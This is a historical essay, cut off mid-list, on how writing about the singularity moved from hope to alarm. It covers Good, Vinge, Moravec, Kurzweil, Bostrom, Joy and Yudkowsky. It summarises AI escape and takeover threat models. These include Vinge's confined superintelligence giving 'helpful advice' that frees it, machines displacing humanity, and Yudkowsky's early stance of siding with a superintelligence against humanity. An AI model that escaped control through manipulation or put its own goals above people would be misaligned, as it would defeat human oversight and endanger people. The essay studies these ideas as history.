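# How academic writing on the singularity moved from opportunity to risk, 1990s to 2020s

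## What is the singularity, and what would count as a change in how scholars frame it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast and too strange for existing models to predict. The idea goes back to remarks by mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with a 2005 bestseller. Most people who discussed the singularity in the 1990s were transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and many looked forward to it. By the 2020s scholars were writing about much the same event as a possible catastrophe, usually under other names.

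The old term "singularity" has recently come back into use. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, collects announcements from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and several others that the singularity has begun. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in a letter that it started on January 1, 2026, but conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". This vagueness makes it hard to trace attitudes to the singularity over thirty years, because two writers who seem to disagree about it may have different events in mind.

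### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann in which accelerating technology and changes in how people live seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Both men knew the technical sense, but it is unknown whether either meant it.

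Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it contains less than they suggest. It is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, printed without quotation marks just after a remark of von Neumann's that has them. In it, Ulam doesn't mention machines or judge whether the end of familiar human affairs would be welcome. Vinge noticed that machines were missing. He thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

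The idea of the ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined it as a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention anyone need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

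Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If we treat intelligence as a single quantity and each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 percent, then after fifty generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine ever gets beyond about 1.21 times the starting level, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good's premises require. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink too fast, and Good gave no argument that the gains would meet this condition.

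*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction of the case, makes the missing assumption explicit. Its premises are that human-level AI will exist within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that AI far beyond the human level will follow within decades of that. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which are disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. For example, people might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research that leads to it. Whether a singularity happens therefore depends partly on how people judge it, which is one reason its framing matters.

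Good's judgement was mixed. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, Good noted that someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. The docility condition is also odd, because Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, which means it would have to be fairly obedient before anyone had learned how to make it obedient.

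Scholars who quote Good often leave out that condition. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, ended the quotation just before it, and so did Chalmers. These omissions aren't evidence of optimism, since Chalmers listed "an end to the human race" among the possible results a page or two later, and Good left the condition out when restating the argument at the end of the 1965 paper. Still, readers who know Good only from such quotations have seen a more optimistic argument than the one Good made.

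Alan Turing wrote about the dangers of thinking machines before Good did. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a 1951 passage in which Turing wrote that such machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a 1959 lecture, Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. The danger had been described decades before the 1990s, so any later change in framing cannot have been its discovery.

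### Three names that overlap

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and found three main groups among them. The first is accelerating change, which is roughly Kurzweil's sense. The second is a prediction horizon, a point past which forecasting fails, for which Sandberg cited Vinge. The third is Good's intelligence explosion, which leads to superintelligence. Sandberg also reported that some critics wanted to drop the term.

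The most literal of the nine meanings is that progress becomes infinite at a finite date. It comes from growth equations of the form dX/dt = g·X^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and knowledge stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. With φ equal to 2 and knowledge initially growing at 2 percent a year, that takes fifty years. A scholar can reject this meaning without rejecting Good's. Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, believe progress will literally become infinite, and complained that the word "singularity" had led others to assume that the whole idea requires this and to ignore the idea as unphysical.

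Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers described it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much less capable system, with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It is close to what Chalmers called simply "AI".

"AGI" and "superintelligence" are names for kinds of system, while "singularity" is a name for an event or a process. Either kind of system could arrive without a singularity. Engineers might build AGI and then find further improvement slow and expensive, or superintelligence might arrive by small steps over a century, giving everybody's models time to adjust. In practice, many writers use the terms for one story. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,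 treated "intelligence explosion", "technological singularity" and "the Singularity" as successive labels for the same thing. They described the aim of their organisation, the Singularity Institute, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it, so the word "Singularity" in a title is evidently no proof that the author is hopeful.

### What framing is

The standard definition of framing comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of that subject. Frames typically define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a frame need not do all four. Entman's example is American coverage of foreign news during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors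 and recommended American support for the other side.

A frame can change people's choices even when they agree on the facts. Entman described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

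Writing about superintelligence fits Entman's scheme fairly well. In the opportunity framing, the problem is disease, poverty and death, the cause is too little intelligence to deal with them, delay means more deaths, and the remedy is to build a superintelligent machine. In the risk framing, the problem is a catastrophe, the cause is a powerful system with the wrong goals or no reliable controls, haste is reckless, and the remedy is safety research or restraint. The same author can hold all the factual beliefs in both framings.

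A recent example is *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers by Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark said that rapid AI progress would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", then announced that the lecture would concentrate on the benefits. A preface promised more on the risks in later issues of the newsletter in which it appeared. Anyone who read only the lecture would correctly classify it under opportunity, but would mistakenly classify Clark the same way.

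Entman cautions that most frames are defined by what they leave out as well as by what they include, so a reader has to look for missing dangers or benefits. He also warns researchers against simply adding up positive and negative statements as if all carried equal weight. A paper with forty sentences on curing disease and one on extinction may still be mainly about extinction, if that one sentence is the thesis and the other forty show what is at stake.

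### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Scholars could change whether they judge the singularity good or bad, how likely they think it is, or what they call it, and any one of these could change without the others. An invented example is "The singularity will probably come this century, and it will free humanity from disease and want." Each version below changes one of the three.

- Verdict: "The singularity will probably come this century, and it will leave humanity extinct or powerless."
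- Plausibility: "The singularity will almost certainly not come this century, though it would free humanity from disease and want."
- Name: "Superintelligence will probably come this century, and it will free humanity from disease and want."

The framing shifts from opportunity to risk only when scholars change their judgement of whether the singularity would be good or bad. In crude data, a change in vocabulary or in how likely scholars think the event is could easily look like the same shift. If scholars replace "singularity" with "superintelligence", a search for the older word will show a false collapse in interest. If researchers who always thought the event would be terrible, but considered the idea absurd, come to find it likely, they will start publishing on the danger. The literature will then become more negative even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the event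 would be good or bad.

The three do interact. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, observed that a frame gains power once a widely accepted term conveys it, as "affirmative action" does. "Singularity" does not imply a good or bad outcome, whereas "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a threat of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, presents the subject as a danger. Scholars who adopt such a vocabulary may find the hopeful version harder to state, whatever they privately expect.

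### Which texts count

Academic writing here means journal articles, books from university presses and conference papers. A history based only on those would be very short, and leaving out web essays and institute reports would omit most of the 1990s. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good's article had been largely unappreciated in its day, and that most of the later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Academic papers also rely on that material. Sandberg's list of the singularity's meanings, in a conference paper, cites an institute's web page and the FAQ of the Extropians, a transhumanist group.

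Including informal texts can distort the comparison. If the 1990s sample consists of enthusiasts' essays and the 2020s sample of journal articles, any difference in tone may come from the venue, since journals discourage rapturous writing in every decade. A fair comparison matches essays with essays and articles with articles, and uses the informal texts mainly to show where academic authors got their ideas. Web pages also change. Chalmers noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021, had since been labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate, though the essay remains good evidence of what he thought in 1996.

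### The three-stage account as a hypothesis

In the usual story, transhumanists in the 1990s hoped for the singularity. Academics then dismissed it, when they noticed it at all. Later, and especially by the 2020s, academics began to treat much the same event as a danger. This story may well be right in outline, but each stage of it could be false.

The claim about hope would be false if the leading texts of the 1990s discussed the dangers, including their causes and remedies, about as prominently as the benefits. An isolated warning would not refute it. The claim about dismissal requires evidence that academics considered the idea and rejected it, rather than ignored it. Chalmers's remark that Good's article went largely unappreciated fits neglect at least as well as rejection. The claim about alarm depends on the share of writing that treats superintelligence as a danger, because the number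 of papers on AI of every kind has grown enormously. If hopeful papers multiplied just as fast as alarmed ones, the balance between the two framings would not have changed.

The order of the stages could also be wrong. Hope, dismissal and alarm may have coexisted in different communities throughout the period, with only their relative prominence changing. Even a clear shift from hope to alarm would not show that individual scholars had changed their minds, because the enthusiasts of the 1990s could have remained enthusiastic while newcomers expressed the alarm. Comparing the same scholars' work from the start and end of the period would show whether their views changed.

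## Was the singularity mainly an opportunity in the writing of the 1990s?

Many writers on the singularity in the 1990s looked forward to it, but the decade's central text is full of foreboding. Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and subtitled it "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In the abstract he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then asked whether anyone could prevent this or, if not, guide events so that humans survive.

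### Vinge's argument

Vinge had been writing about the idea for a decade. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, he called a 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". By 1993 he had four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
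- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Vinge expected the event within thirty years, mainly because hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

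He expected rapid change afterwards because of an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, because each variation has to be tested in the world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, and could use that speed to create even more intelligent minds.

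Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also the end of progress.

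If a singularity was possible, however, he thought it was bound to come, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government were terrified of the outcome. The argument is strong against a ban by one country, but weaker against a ban that all the major powers want and can police. Dozens of states agreed in the 1970s to give up biological weapons, which suggests that broad agreement on a ban is possible, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

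Vinge also did not expect anyone to control the machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could confine superhuman machines or bind them with rules, and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One minute for the masters would be like nearly two years for the prisoner, which is enough time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models. AI researchers now call this loss the alignment tax, meaning the performance that developers give up to make a system pursue the goals they intend.

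Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. Superhuman minds might use human-level minds as components, some doing nothing but processing signals and others humanlike but so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital in our era. He also complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of the intelligence explosion, which is that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

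Vinge placed what hope he had in intelligence amplification, which starts from people. He thought this would be much easier than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, building software that combined an artist's judgement with a machine's graphics, and treating the internet as a joint human and machine tool. He also proposed connecting computers to nerves, and giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

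Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route to the singularity, but he admitted that it wasn't. An informal reviewer had warned him that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". He also thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition. Even the best outcome, in which people might become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows, troubled him. A mind that never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop", and one that did grow might lose all sympathy with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the categories of good and evil.

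In Entman's terms, Vinge identified a problem (survival) and a cause (competition) but offered hardly any remedy. He compared humanity's influence to that of someone who can choose the push that starts an avalanche but doesn't know which push is right. The danger is at least as prominent in the paper as the benefits, and a whole section explains why nobody can avoid it, so the paper isn't evidence of a purely hopeful decade. It also differs somewhat from the modern risk framing, because the research Vinge recommended would have advanced the singularity by another route.

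In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly revised version of his paper, Vinge kept the sentence about extinction. He cut a passage on the dream of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and a remark that a mind arising from the whole internet might be a nightmare, so the balance between opportunity and risk stayed about the same. Five years later he was still worried. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer, and feared that two states racing each other to superintelligence might take such risks in the final hours that they caused a real extinction.

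### Machines as heirs

Moravec had calmly imagined humanity's replacement five years before Vinge's paper. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent robots as the children of human minds, who would work for their parents for a while and then leave them to fade away. He thought little would be lost, since the robots could remember almost everything about their makers. People who wanted to join the robots could let a robot surgeon replace their brains, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. In the scenario for *Robot* (1998), people who preferred to stay as they were would fare a little better, keeping the earth while competition was fierce everywhere else.

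In this scenario, humans disappear or end up on a reservation, which many later scholars would call an existential catastrophe. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's descendants, so he could regard much the same outcome as a success. Two writers could therefore agree completely about what was going to happen, yet one could present it as an opportunity and the other as a risk.

Yudkowsky was similarly enthusiastic early on. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled reading a sentence of Vinge's about a place where extrapolation breaks down, and deciding at once to devote his life to it. Within months, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it in *Sites* (1996), a message to a transhumanist mailing list, and gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

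The essay contains a calculation that Chalmers later quoted. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years that researchers spend working on it. Once machines as capable as humans take over the research, the next doubling still takes two years. But the machines then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the sequence long before then, and the calculation also depends on each doubling being no harder than the last.

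Yudkowsky also insisted that humans could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves and that discussing life after the singularity was futile, but by 1998 he had a reason to hurry towards it. He argued that if moral questions have true answers, a superintelligence will be better than we are at finding them and acting on them, so people who don't know what is ultimately good should aim to create one. He did not know whether it would upgrade humans or take them apart for their atoms, and he warned readers that he would side with the singularity against humanity if the two came into conflict. He conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was merely a product of evolution.

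Yudkowsky's argument also needs the premise, which he hardly defended, that a mind which knows what is good will want to do it. Vinge found the view attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many of the most persuasive ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

### The Extropians and three kinds of hope

Yudkowsky had announced his essay to the Extropians, the best-known organised transhumanists of the decade. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and put "dynamic optimism" among the movement's principles. A passage from the magazine, quoted in Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, describes a turning point in history at which AI, nanotechnology, self-modification and physical immortality promise to transform almost every aspect of existence.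 On the more modest, practical side, the magazine carried advertisements for mail-order smart drugs.

This is almost purely opportunity framing, but the opportunity was not specifically the singularity, because AI was one item on a list and people might achieve some of the others without it. More was sceptical about the singularity. In 1998 he wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he saw no reason why it should quickly produce superintelligence, since the many human-level minds already in the world had not made themselves much smarter. He also did not think that a superintelligence could transform the world overnight, because it would need money, partners and physical experiments, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it.

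At the time, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first, so later gains get harder. Others disputed Vinge's claim that the world beyond the singularity was unknowable. Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the claim were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could foresee the results of their actions. Few critics in that debate dwelt on danger to humans, and one critic, the science fiction writer David Brin, thought it would be more dangerous to have no singularity. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save civilisation.

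Hopes of this kind are older than the word "singularity". Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace transhumanist political projects back to the early twentieth century. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021), an article in *History and Theory*, is the fullest attempt to sort the more recent ones. It uses mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards and concentrates on three projects: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence.

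Taillandier identifies three posthuman futures, and connects them with three liberal ideas of who or what makes history:

- Promethean: individuals use technology to remake themselves and gain unlimited liberty.
- Spontaneous: the market brings the future about by organising knowledge.
- Scalar: people rationally add up individual interests over the long term.

Taillandier finds these ideas partly in conflict, and the distinction between them helps explain why writers with similar forecasts disagreed about the danger. Vinge expected competition to reward whoever removed the safeguards, while More expected the economy to absorb superintelligence gradually. Which picture is plausible depends on whether buyers and governments prefer slightly more powerful machines or safe ones. The scalar idea can also support either framing, opportunity or risk, because a larger potential future means a greater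 loss if humanity dies out early. Taillandier's evidence is a selection of texts, so it shows what kinds of hope existed but not how common each was.

### Bostrom on whether it could be done

Much of the decade's writing was about feasibility, with little on whether the result would be good. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began with hardware, estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, which transmit signals about 100 times a second. At 5 bits a signal, that comes to 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which Bostrom gave as 10^17. Moravec had estimated a much lower figure, 10^14, by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job and scaling up to the whole brain.

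The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and the higher figure between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning rules and initial structure, and offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about them in fifteen years. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help build better AIs and engineers could copy a skill one machine had learned straight into others.

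He asked only near the end whether people would want to build such a thing. He was confident that they would, and mentioned better drugs, relief from boring or dangerous jobs, entertainment and military advantage. He then acknowledged that superintelligence might threaten the survival of the human species, and that people disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee its obedience or even its harmlessness. He thought development might well go ahead even without a guarantee, because people might be unable to agree on a ban, or might believe, much as Moravec did, that the gradual displacement of humans by machines was not a bad outcome. He ended the paper's conclusion by predicting that superior artificial intellects "will probably be created nevertheless".

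Bostrom's paper is mainly about whether superintelligence is plausible. It ends with the danger, but the danger takes up only one paragraph and two sentences of a long technical argument, and Bostrom proposed nothing to reduce it. The benefits get even less space. In a 2008 postscript, he clarified that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 without meaning to deny that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability below 50 percent.

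In the 1998 debate over Vinge's idea, Bostrom already described what would become a standard example of the danger. He said there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one. He thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He therefore accepted that great intelligence does not guarantee good aims, which Yudkowsky at the time did not, but he lacked a reason to think the mistake likely.

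### Kurzweil's promise

Kurzweil was the most widely read of the hopeful writers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he forecast that machines would claim to be conscious by 2029, and that by the end of the twenty-first century there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. The book also contains warnings. Kurzweil quoted at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how people might come to depend on machines so completely that they could no longer switch them off. He disagreed with Kaczynski's remedy of dismantling industrial society.

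*The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil described the coming period as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with all of its consequences. He also promised that people would gain power over their fates, live as long as they wanted and fully understand human thinking. By the end of the century, he wrote, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. He expected humans to merge with their technology, which would leave no separate race of machines to fear. He thought that commentators who expected humanity to lose something vital had misunderstood what the technology would become.

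Kurzweil's favourite topic was exponential growth, and one of his illustrations was a story about a lake. Its owner sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. A few weeks and seven doublings later, the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. Kurzweil told the story as a lesson in forecasting, but it would serve equally well as a warning about acting too late. He could take danger seriously when it came up. When a Nobel laureate dismissed safety concerns about self-replicating nanotechnology because it was a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that, with progress accelerating, it was twenty-five years off. But he left his disagreement with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in 2000 that such technologies might end humanity, until the eighth chapter. The book puts its promises first and is organised around them, so by Entman's standard of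 salience it frames the singularity as an opportunity. Kurzweil kept the same basic hope in a 2024 sequel.

### Who was hopeful, and where they published

Very little of this literature counts as academic writing in the strict sense. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, and Oxford University Press published *Robot*. Vinge's paper appeared in a NASA conference volume and Bostrom's article in a journal of futures studies. Counting Vinge's paper is generous, since nine of the thirty numbered entries in its list of sources are works of fiction, two of them his own.

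None of these four texts presents the singularity simply as a benefit to humanity. Vinge feared it, Bostrom was mainly interested in when it might come, and Moravec was optimistic largely on behalf of the machines. The most confident promises to human beings appeared in a magazine, on a mailing list and in books for the general public. The view of the singularity as an opportunity did prevail among the Extropians and in Kurzweil's books, and Yudkowsky held an extreme version of it. Academics never settled on that view, and very few of them wrote about the subject.

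Comparing *Extropy* with the journals of the 2020s would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the writing changed. Comparing Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early work with their later work is fairer, since both kept writing about superintelligence for decades.

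## How did some of the same writers come to see superintelligence as a danger?

Between 2000 and 2012, Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked out why superintelligence might be lethal. Yudkowsky had to reverse his earlier view, while Bostrom, who had already mentioned the danger in 1998, mainly gave it more weight. Both still hoped for an enormous posthuman future, and that hope became one of their main reasons for caution. The best-known warning of the time came from an engineer outside their circle.

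### Bill Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. Joy thought Kurzweil was understating the dangers, and was most troubled by the passage by Kaczynski. He then found Moravec's *Robot*, which compares humans to the marsupials of South America. Placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of these marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge forming. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford them.

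Joy took much of his evidence from the optimists, including Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy first changed his mind about how plausible the machines were. He had regarded sentient robots as science fiction until someone he respected told him they were near. Then, in the summer of 1999, a physicist convinced him that molecular electronics was practical, and he concluded that computers could keep improving for another thirty years.

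Joy had also read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and come away feeling calm about nanotechnology. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

Joy's main fear was that robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines might copy themselves and get out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials, but he thought a small group might soon need only knowledge to do comparable damage. He said very little about the goals a superintelligence might have. He came closest when he remarked that his career trying to make software reliable had taught him that people overestimate their design abilities.

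Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. He admitted that inspections would be harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit.

Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in a reply to Joy's essay that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN. Bostrom discussed the subject with Joy and thanked him in print. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky accepted relinquishment, and both still wanted somebody to build a superintelligence. They came to believe in the danger by other routes.

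### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of blog posts about his earlier mistakes, calling his former selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2000" and so on. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he reconstructed the argument that had once convinced him that building a superintelligence must be right.

The young Yudkowsky concluded that finding the meaning of life required a superintelligence, since philosophers had failed to find it for 2,500 years. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is equally valuable, so this possibility gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. If q is the probability that life does have a meaning, the expected advantage of building a superintelligence is q times its advantage in a meaningful world, plus (1 − q) times zero. However small q is, only the meaningful case affects the decision, and in that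 case somebody needs to find out what the meaning is.

The argument also seemed to answer the fear of extinction. It implied that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity only if that was the right thing to do, or if nothing was right, in which case there were no grounds for objecting.

The arithmetic is correct, but the list of cases leaves out a world in which some things matter a great deal and a very intelligent machine knows this but doesn't care.

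His first doubt, in 2000, was much smaller. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. On his premises, there would be nothing particularly right about respecting that preference. But such people would have a motive to support a rival project, and he found the idea of fighting over the intelligence explosion unbearable. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to stay alive. So he began to design a fallback morality in case a superintelligence did not derive its goals from pure logic. He still thought this unlikely, but designing the fallback made him ask how a programmer could write a morality into a machine.

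In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", and argued that human psychology is a poor guide to how an AI would behave. Evolution gave people motives that make them resent servitude, but an AI would have no such motives unless its design included them. According to the Alignment Forum's short summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the document is more about the structure of a goal system than about which goals to put in it. Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should treat its programmers' description of its goal as evidence of what they were aiming at, so that it would have a reason to accept a correction if the description turned out to be faulty.

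Yudkowsky first circulated his work on Friendly AI among the Extropians. He put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment in that early version's table of contents, and a plus sign beside selective support. A popular introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, appeared on Kurzweil's website in May 2001. Much of the first sustained work on the danger therefore reached readers through the same channels as the hopeful writing.

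Yudkowsky still regarded Friendliness as a precaution. In 2001 he did not know whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible, and he wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he changed his mind while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot included a physical effect that forced particular outcomes to happen without thinking about them. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence and saw that all three were what he called optimisation processes, which narrow the future to a small range of possibilities.

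The word "goal" had misled him, because it suggests a person who might reflect on what is worth wanting. He now pictured a mechanism that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and a function to score those results. The same mechanism would steer towards a different future if it had a different scoring function, and that function could favour paperclips as easily as anything else.

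He also saw that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as stored energy and computers with no programs to run, and that humanity would have died in the process. This is presumably because a machine still looking for its ultimate goal can already tell that energy and computing power will help with almost any goal.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described realising that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a machine. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in the comments that this was a risky strategy. Legg thought making an AI friendly would take longer than making it powerful, so a cautious group would probably not finish first. He also thought people working on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that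 a researcher who is thinking about rivals and how much time is left cannot see what the problem requires. This doesn't really answer Legg's point that a safe design is of little use if somebody else has already switched on an unsafe one. That point is Vinge's old argument about competition, applied to a single research group.

These posts are memoirs meant to teach clear thinking, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events, or even the years. Texts from the time confirm that he changed his judgment of much the same event. Six years after he had valued the singularity above humanity, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "the hard part" was designing a goal framework that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

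### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom did not need a conversion of this kind. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the danger a name and a place in a larger theory. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. He defined it as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided existential risks into four classes:

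- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster, for example because somebody releases a destructive self-replicating machine.
- Crunches: human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, for example because a repressive world government stops technological progress for good.
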